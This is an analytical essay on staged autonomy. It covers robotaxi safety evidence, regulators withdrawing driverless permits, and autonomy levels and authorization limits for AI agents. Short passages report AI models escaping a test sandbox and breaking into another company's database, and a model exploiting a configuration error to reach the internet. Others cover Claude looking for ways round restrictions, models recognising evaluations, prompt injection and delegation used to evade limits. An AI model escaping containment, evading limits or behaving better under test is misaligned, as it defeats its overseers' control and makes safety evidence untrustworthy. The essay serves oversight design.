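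Most of the researchers work for Waymo, and critics want independent analysis. Waymo replies that it publishes its data for others to check. A study with the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles, although Waymo staff took part in it too. Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The average is still a reasonable comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, since it represents the traffic they join. It is a weaker guide for a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver in a new car.

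Underreporting complicates the comparison, because Waymo reports minor bumps that most people would never mention. Comparing only crashes severe enough to trigger an airbag largely avoids this problem, and Waymo does well on that measure too. Critics also point out that the company chooses where and when its cars drive. The street adjustment accounts for part of this, but not for Waymo stopping its service in some weather.

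The total number of crashes is a poor measure of a growing fleet's safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

The evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries on city streets is strong. It covers too few miles to compare deaths, since human drivers would average only about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles at the national rate cited earlier. The study also covered only surface streets, so it could not justify a move to freeways.

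Tesla says on its website that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries. The word "caused" could exclude crashes that Tesla attributes to other drivers, so the statement is not comparable with Waymo's rates.

### Who can withdraw authority, and how

Engineers and regulators need to settle the terms of a withdrawal before they need one. California's deployment rules cover most of them:

| Question | California's answer |
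|---|---|
| What can trigger it? | An imminent hazard, false safety information, an open federal recall of the driving system, or undisclosed functions, among other grounds |
| Who decides? | The DMV, immediately in those cases and usually after 30 days' notice in others |
| What may the company still do? | Possibly run a smaller fleet, in a smaller area, for fewer hours or with a driver aboard |
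| What restores authority? | Data that satisfy the DMV that the company has corrected the deficiencies |

A company that objects to an immediate restriction can ask for a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold it within 21. The restriction applies in the meantime, so a delay burdens the company instead of other road users. For short emergencies, local officials can close an area to driverless cars, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.

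The company can act sooner than a regulator but loses money by doing so, so it helps to write down specific triggers in advance and give a named safety manager the power to act on them. California's "imminent hazard" is a judgement about the likelihood of severe injury. A simpler internal rule could return safety drivers to all freeway cars if a driverless car enters a closed freeway lane, and keep them there until engineers know why it did.

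### Cruise in October 2023

California reduced the authority of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, before suspending it. After a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in San Francisco in August 2023, the DMV had the company halve its fleet, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night. This reduced the chances of an accident, but the remaining cars had the same software and fallback as before.

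On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and then stopped. The car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and moved the car to the edge of the road. Pulling over is a good fallback after a minor collision, but the pedestrian was under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It considered the cars unsafe and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to show officials the full video, but a bad internet connection interrupted it, and nobody told the officials about the dragging. If a regulator cannot rely on a company's reports, it has little basis for deciding how much authority the company's cars can safely keep.

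Cruise kept its permit to test with drivers. It stopped driverless operation throughout the United States and recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision. In 2024 it started again in Phoenix, first with people driving manually and then with safety drivers supervising the system, but it never resumed a public driverless service. In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators, and in December General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work.

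### Waymo's freeways in 2026

Waymo's case shows a narrower withdrawal and a failed attempt to restore authority:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo begins driverless rides on California freeways |
| May 2026 | It pauses freeway rides after cars drive into construction zones |
| June 2026 | It recalls almost 3,900 vehicles over the problem |
| July 2026 | It resumes freeway driving |
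| 5 November 2026 | Three cars enter a closed construction zone on Route 101 |
| 6 November 2026 | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November 2026 | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways |

Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) gives the dates on which freeway driving began and resumed. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV noted the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective action. Nobody was hurt and no car crashed on Route 101, so a crash rate would not have shown the danger to the people working there, which is why it matters to count close calls.

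*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo also stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets and continued testing with specialists at the wheel. Driverless service on surface streets continued. This division makes sense if the fault is limited to freeways, but city streets also have construction sites and police directing traffic. Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*, citing Reuters, reports that Waymo later filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections with manual traffic control. The second recall suggests that part of the problem extended beyond freeways.

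Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards. It has not announced how many tests it will require. Miles would be a poor measure, since most freeway miles contain no construction. Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 closed zones. If a car meets one closure every 500 miles, that would take 1.5 million miles with safety drivers. Staged closures on a test track could provide many encounters faster, though with less variety. If three cars pass the same cones one after another, their passes should count as roughly one trial, because the cars run the same software and encounter nearly the same scene.

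A company may also have to satisfy more than one regulator. On 3 December 2026 the Public Utilities Commission decided that when it suspends a permit only because the DMV has acted, the DMV's reinstatement can be enough to restore the permit, unless there is a separate passenger safety issue. Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026) reports that Waymo, Tesla and Zoox had asked for this. The decision removes a duplicate review but makes the DMV's judgement of the evidence more important.

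### Pressure to shorten the stages

A safety driver's wages make a robotaxi more expensive than an ordinary taxi, so a company earns little from its system until it removes the driver. Investors watch for that step. CFi.CN reports that Morgan Stanley analysts called the removal of Aurora's observers a key milestone towards large-scale commercial use in 2027. Aurora planned to grow from 30 trucks to 200 by the end of 2026, and FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports a production target of 1,000 a year.

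Competition adds to the pressure. Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, and the two companies have been overtaking each other in registrations there. A registered car is not necessarily carrying passengers, but if every registered car drove equally far, the November fleet would cover in one day what the May fleet covered in five weeks. A fault too rare to appear in the spring could then appear several times before engineers understood it.

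Companies can also choose where to begin. Kara Kockelman, a civil engineer at the University of Texas, told Texas Public Radio that permissive state rules helped bring Waymo and Tesla to Austin. According to Sidley, a bill in Congress would stop states from restricting driverless vehicles whose manufacturers have prepared a safety case. Uniform rules would stop companies from seeking out the most permissive state, but this bill might also remove powers like those California used against Waymo.

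If Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, delaying their use on city streets also leads to some avoidable injuries. That is a good reason to expand a service in conditions where its record is strong, but not to add freeways or flooded roads before testing the cars on them.

Commercial decisions about the vehicle can make it harder to put a safety driver back. In a converted ordinary car, a company can do this the next morning. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, and Tesla has invited selected customers to buy Cybercabs, with deliveries planned for December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). If a regulator required a safety driver in a Cybercab, Tesla would have to add controls, use a different car or stop the service.

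## Giving AI agents autonomy in stages

An AI agent may have dozens of controls, and its user can give it a different job every hour, whereas a driverless taxi has one job and a handful of controls. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, whose Claude models power many agents, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling other software or sending messages to other agents. The language model at the centre of an agent reads the task, picks a tool, and uses the result to pick the next one, so it works in a closed loop, like the controller of a water tank.

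### What authority means for an agent

Suppose a shop wants an agent to answer customers' emails and handle refunds. The shop can limit the agent's authority in at least six ways:

| Dimension | At first use | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Search the orders, draft replies | Also send replies and issue refunds |
| Permissions | Read order records | Change them |
| Money | None | €50 per refund, €500 a day |
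| Network access | The shop's own systems | Also the websites of two couriers |
| Running time | One email, at most 50 tool calls | The whole day's queue |
| Acts that need approval | Every reply | Refunds above €50, closing an account |

The shop can enforce most of these limits outside the model by giving the agent a user account that lacks the other permissions. Writing "never refund more than €50" in the agent's instructions is weaker, because the model may misapply the rule or a customer's email may contain text designed to override it (prompt injection).

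The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies, distinguishes an agent's authority, the permissions it has, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach a goal. An agent that plans a week of research but can only read documents has a lot of autonomy and little authority. A staged plan has to limit both.

Agents can also give work to other agents. Under the World Economic Forum's rule, the second agent may do only what both have permission to do. If the refund agent, with its limit of €50, calls a payments agent with a limit of €5,000, the limit for that job stays at €50. Without this rule, an agent could get around its limits by passing the work to an agent with broader permissions.

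### Levels based on the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what is left for the user to do:

| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | The agent acts only on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | The user edits the plan and can take over the agent's work |
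| 3 | Consultant | The agent, after asking for advice | The user comments, pauses the agent and requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | The user approves certain actions and helps when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | The user can read a log and switch the agent off |

The paper illustrates all five levels with the same agent, tools and task, a report on the use of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms. At level 4, the agent chooses the sources and data itself and stops only when it needs things like a password or a decision on the report's format. Developers therefore choose how much autonomy an agent has, and even a very capable agent can work at level 1.

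Like the older ten-level scale for automation, these levels do not measure how much harm a system can do, so an agent that can only read files may be at level 4, the same as one that can delete them. Feng and colleagues partly address this by proposing that an outside body test each agent and issue a certificate stating the highest level at which it may run. The certificate would be valid only for a particular model, instructions, tools and setting. If the developer changed any of these, it would lapse until the body had reviewed the new version, though a minor change could get a quicker review.

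To find an agent's level, testers would first give it a set of tasks with no help. If it reached the pass mark, it would be rated level 5. If not, they would add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passed. This measures how little help the agent needs to finish its work, not how safely it works alone. An agent could pass by completing 95% of its tasks even if it deleted a customer's files during one of the others. Feng and colleagues offer the method as an early idea, and it would need a separate count of harmful actions before anyone used it to grant authority.

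### Promotion after a clean record

The five levels come without a rule for moving an agent up. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes one for self-driving laboratories, in which an AI system plans experiments and robots carry them out. Its scale runs from 0 to 5:

- At level 0 people run the laboratory and the AI advises them.
- At level 1 a person approves each step.
- At level 2 the AI acts while a person watches continuously.
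- At level 3 it works alone within a strict operating envelope, with a person on standby.
- At level 4 it works alone for long periods, with occasional checks.
- Level 5 has no human involvement, and the proposal treats it as out of reach for present systems.

A system typically needs several hundred successful operations without an incident to move from level 2 to level 3. It automatically drops to a lower level if it has an incident or breaks a limit. It can start moving up again only after engineers have found the cause and checked the correction.

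An AI agent that has completed 300 operations without a failure could still fail about 1% of the time, or about ten times a week in a laboratory that runs 1,000 operations a week. That rate is acceptable if a failure means spoiling a sample, but not if it means mixing two chemicals that give off a poisonous gas.

Automatic demotion is the better half of the rule because nobody has to argue for it while an experiment is behind schedule. But it gives staff a reason not to report small incidents, so the incident count should come from the machines' own records. *Safe-SDL* calls for signed logs that nobody can alter afterwards.

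### A permit for each job

The World Economic Forum would have a company write an authorization profile for each job it gives an agent. The same agent would need one profile for refunds and another for ordering stock. The profile has seven sections:

1. The agent's purpose and the limits of its task
2. The people, systems, data and countries involved
3. Which actions it may take freely, which need a check and which it may never take
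4. The technical controls that enforce those limits
5. The evidence needed for release and for each later widening
6. Monitoring, incidents and a record of changes
7. Who has signed, and when they must review the decision

The company completes the profile in three phases: design, preparation and live operation. It may not start the next phase until it has met conditions set in advance. During preparation, it tests how the agent handles ambiguous requests, broken tools and deliberate attacks in a sandbox, an isolated copy of its working systems. The first live version has few permissions, and the company needs new evidence and new signatures to expand them. A change in the agent's tools, task or surroundings also leads to a review.

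For early uses, the World Economic Forum recommends tasks where mistakes are minor and reversible and people already agree on what a good result looks like. The shop might start with questions about delivery times, where staff can compare the agent's drafts with their own past replies. The guide also suggests spending caps, since an agent that keeps repeating a step can run up a large computing bill.

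Like the European rule on trading algorithms, the guide lets the company set the figures, so a manager could choose a threshold that no agent would fail. But the profile at least makes someone write down the threshold and who accepted the risk before there is pressure to raise the limits.

### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue against developing agents at the top of these scales. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code without human constraints. They argue that the risk to people grows as users give up more control. An agent with more access can expose more private data and is more useful to an attacker, and an early mistake can spread through many later steps before anyone sees it. Agents with partial autonomy offer many of the same benefits, so full autonomy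 adds a lot of risk for a small gain.

One example is a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported a large Soviet missile attack. People compared the warning with other sources and found the error. A fully automatic response would have had no such check.

Feng and colleagues partly agree. They write that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, except in closed environments, where mistakes cannot reach the outside world, and for material so complex that a user's corrections would make the result worse.

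The argument is convincing for an agent with open-ended tools, because no record of trouble-free use could cover everything it might do. It is weaker for a system with a narrow job. Software that restores power after a line fault acts without approval, but it can only open and close certain switches, so it is not fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' sense. Most staged plans can therefore follow their conclusion by stopping at a level where fixed limits remain.

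Staging can still lead a company past that point, because each successful stage becomes a reason to grant the next. One remedy is to list at the start the permissions the agent will never get, however good its record.

### How users widen an agent's authority

Anthropic studied how people give AI agents autonomy, using millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Much of its evidence comes from Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. By default, the user has to approve each action, but can turn on automatic approval for a whole session.

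| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

A turn is the work an agent does between starting and next stopping. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes by January 2026. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic attributes part of it to growing trust.

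Anthropic interprets the two rows as a change in how people supervise, with new users checking each step beforehand and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures fit this explanation, but also fit others. Users who approve each step have less need to interrupt because they can refuse a step instead. Experienced users may set harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who had bad results early may also have stopped using the product, which would leave the more trusting users. None of the figures measures how many of the agent's mistakes users catch.

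Anthropic also found that, among companies that build their own agents on its models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, but only 67% on complex ones. A staged plan would usually keep more human involvement in the complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. Engineers would normally respond by making the task smaller or the limits tighter.

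The agent does some of the supervising itself. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stops more often than users interrupt it. These stops are useful but are not an independent check, because a model that has misunderstood the task may not detect any need to ask.

Nearly half of the actions in the wider data were in software engineering, where people can test the result and undo a bad change. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work can take as much expertise as doing it, so the same habits of supervision may be much less safe there.

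### Approval fatigue

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. A rate this high suggests rubber-stamping but doesn't prove it, because it doesn't show which requests users refuse. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful. If users refuse 7% of requests more or less at random, they stop only about 7% of the harmful ones, but if that 7% includes every harmful request, they stop them all.

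People can tell these cases apart by planting errors, as they can with safety drivers. The World Economic Forum recommends holding regular exercises with known answers and rotating the people who approve actions. It also warns that an agent may act faster than anyone can review, and that reviewers may lack the expertise to judge its reasoning.

Asking a person to approve fewer actions probably helps more. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions in its data were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and a person spends two minutes reviewing each, the review takes about 33 hours. If the agent needs approval only for the irreversible actions, about eight at that rate, the review takes about 16 minutes.

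This depends on sorting the actions correctly. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may not reliably identify which of its actions are consequential. A fixed rule outside the model, such as "any message to an outside address needs approval", is cruder but does not depend on the agent's judgement. Anthropic's own model produced the 0.8% estimate, which is an average, so an agent that handles payments will have a much higher share.

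Anthropic opposes laws that would require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because such laws would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The arithmetic still supports the conclusion, provided that a person must still approve the few actions that can't be undone.

### From research to staff to the public

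AI companies also stage the release of the models themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, with a safety review before a model moves to the next:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers | Sandboxes with no live internet access during training of the most advanced models, and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for practical work | More reliance on the model's own behaviour, with system controls and monitoring |
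| External deployment | Customers and the public | The same kinds of protection, for many more users |

The second stage is a large step. Staff can give a model access to more of the internet and to the company's chat system, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the policy. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also release some models to selected partners first, which adds a stage before general release.

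A case from July 2026 shows the benefit of the middle stage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on hard problems for long periods. A limited group of staff tried it, and it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI also changed the training because the model retained its instructions less reliably during long runs. When OpenAI restored access, a monitor could pause a session until the user had reviewed it.

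The early stages are less contained than a test flight over a desert, though. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that in the same month OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to a new aircraft that crashes during a test flight and hits people who were not aboard. OpenAI then disconnected the training of its most advanced models from the live internet. On 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The containment was also a new system, and it had faults that appeared only in use.

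OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An agent that makes a tool call every two seconds could make about 17 more calls in that time, in addition to any it makes before someone notices the problem and gives the order.

OpenAI largely judges its own evidence, and no outside body has the role that California's motor vehicle department has for driverless cars. The company did hold back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions. *Sept 2026 update* (2026), by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigns for stronger control by the foundation, quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, as testifying that the committee had formally requested a delay twice.

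### Prescriptions in Utah and drives on Mars

Two trials gave AI systems much narrower jobs. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The list leaves out injections, drugs for attention disorders and painkillers with a risk of abuse. Under the initial plan, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the software can renew that class without a doctor.

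If the doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the state could claim with 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 1.2%. That would still allow up to 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals, so reviewing the first 250 can reveal a common fault but not a rare and dangerous one. It is sensible to count each class of drug separately, because a good record with blood pressure tablets is weak evidence of safety with antidepressants. But if a patient forgets to mention a new medicine, both the software and a doctor who sees only the software's summary may miss a harmful combination.

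Renewing prescriptions also suits staged introduction because a doctor has already chosen the drug and dose, and the fallback is to send the patient to a doctor as usual. Checking a random sample of renewals after the first 250 would show whether the software's performance was getting worse.

In December 2025 NASA used Anthropic's Claude to plan two drives for its Perseverance rover on Mars. The model analysed images from orbit and data on the slope of the ground, then wrote a series of points for the rover to steer through. Engineers ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

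The engineers changed the plan only slightly. Pictures taken from the ground, which the model had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side of one narrow passage more clearly, so the engineers divided the route there into smaller steps. The correction shows the value of a reviewer who has different information from the planner.

Claude worked in advisory mode and could not move the rover. Two drives are very little evidence of how often its plans would be wrong. But NASA had a good simulator, a clear boundary around the task and a machine that can usually stop and wait a day for new instructions. Many users of agents lack these safeguards.

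### Where the comparison with control engineering fails

An aircraft's operating envelope is defined by quantities that instruments can measure, such as speed and altitude. An AI agent's task often has no measurable boundary. For example, a customer's email may ask for a refund and then for a change of bank details, and the agent has to recognise that the second request is outside its job. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, treats driverless cars as a useful but incomplete comparison, partly because general-purpose robots must interpret open-ended instructions and handle unfamiliar objects.

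Many agents also have no simple fallback. If an agent stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new database, some records are in one place and some in the other. A person who takes over first has to work out what the agent did during the last 45 minutes. Physical machines can have the same problem. A robot that stops suddenly while carrying a load may drop it. The survey concludes that no single response is safe in every case.

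AI agents are also harder to simulate. To predict what an agent will do on the internet, a simulator would have to reproduce other companies' software, the people who answer the agent's messages and the attackers who try to mislead it.

An AI agent's model, instructions and tools change often. According to the survey, evidence about one configuration of a robot cannot be presumed valid after a material change. If a supplier replaces an agent's model every two months, the agent may never complete a long trial with the same model.

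The last difference is that an agent, unlike a heater or an autopilot, may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, its published safety report on the model, describes more signs than before that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. If a model is more careful during tests, a clean test record overstates how well it will behave afterwards.

Agents can also respond to limits differently from conventional controllers. When a heater controller reaches its 1.5-kilowatt cap, it stays there. Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions describes cases in which Claude met a restriction and looked for a way round it. Engineers who set limits for an agent therefore have to assume that it may do the same.

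The evidence is thinnest where agents have the most authority. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, reviewed agents that help to run computer networks and cloud services. They found 13 operational systems with a direct evaluation:

| What the agent may do | Systems |
|---|---|
| Read and summarise information | 1 |
| Query tools to find the cause of a problem | 7 |
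| Propose changes, or make limited ones | 5 |
| Run the network in a closed loop, with independent checks | 0 |

None of the 13 evaluations covered the whole sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, making it, and undoing it if it went wrong. This gap is important because undoing the change is the fallback.

### Which objections the replies meet

Supporters of staging have four main replies. Each meets some of the objections:

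| Reply | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent a narrow task | The missing envelope, and part of the simulation problem | The agent loses much of its flexibility |
| Allow only reversible actions at first | The missing fallback | Leaked data, sent messages and some payments |
| Enforce limits outside the model | Model updates, and behaviour that changes outside tests | Gaps in the limits, and harm within them |
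| Collect new evidence after each update | Model updates | The cost, and tests that the model recognises |

Much of the comparison with earlier systems holds again when an AI agent's task is narrow. The prescription software has a list of drugs, and the rover's planner had a map. A company can also keep the open-ended part of the work in advisory mode. In *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) would let language models interpret requests and draft changes to a network, but leave the changes to separate systems that check and authorise them. They also argue against rating such a system on a single scale, because it may be very good at diagnosing faults and still have no record of correcting them safely.

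Making an action reversible often takes preparation. Deleting a file is reversible only if there is a backup and someone has practised restoring it. Network engineers often make a change on a few machines first and watch for trouble, so that they can undo a bad change before it reaches the rest. If they start with 1% of 10,000 machines, a bad change affects 100 of them. Once an agent has posted a confidential document in public, the disclosure can't be undone in this way.

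Limits outside the model are the strongest reply. Like a runtime monitor, they work however the agent reached its decision, and they also work whether or not it believes it is being tested. *Safe-SDL* places a filter between the AI and the laboratory equipment, which changes each command as little as it can. Suppose a flask must stay below 80 °C, and the filter lets its temperature T rise by at most

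0.1 × (80 − T) degrees a minute.

At 70 °C the limit is 1 degree a minute. If the AI asks for half a degree, the command goes through unchanged, and if it asks for 3 degrees, the filter reduces the rate to 1. At 78 °C the limit is 0.2. This works because a sensor can measure temperature. No sensor measures whether an email is misleading, so the shop can limit who receives the agent's messages and how many it sends, but can't easily limit what they say.

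The shop can get new evidence after an update without repeating the whole trial. It could keep several hundred old emails, with the right answers, and run each new version of the agent on them before returning it to work with smaller limits for a week. This would show whether the new version had become worse at familiar tasks, but it would not reveal new kinds of mistake, and a model might recognise the emails as a test.

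Early use with little authority gives better evidence on that point, since the emails, customers and refunds are real. But a model that can recognise a test may also notice that its limits are tight and that people are watching. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent with aims that conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. A good record with a limit of €50 per refund would then be weak evidence of how the agent would behave with a limit of €5,000. None of the four replies removes this doubt, so the limits that protect against the worst outcomes should not depend on the agent's record.
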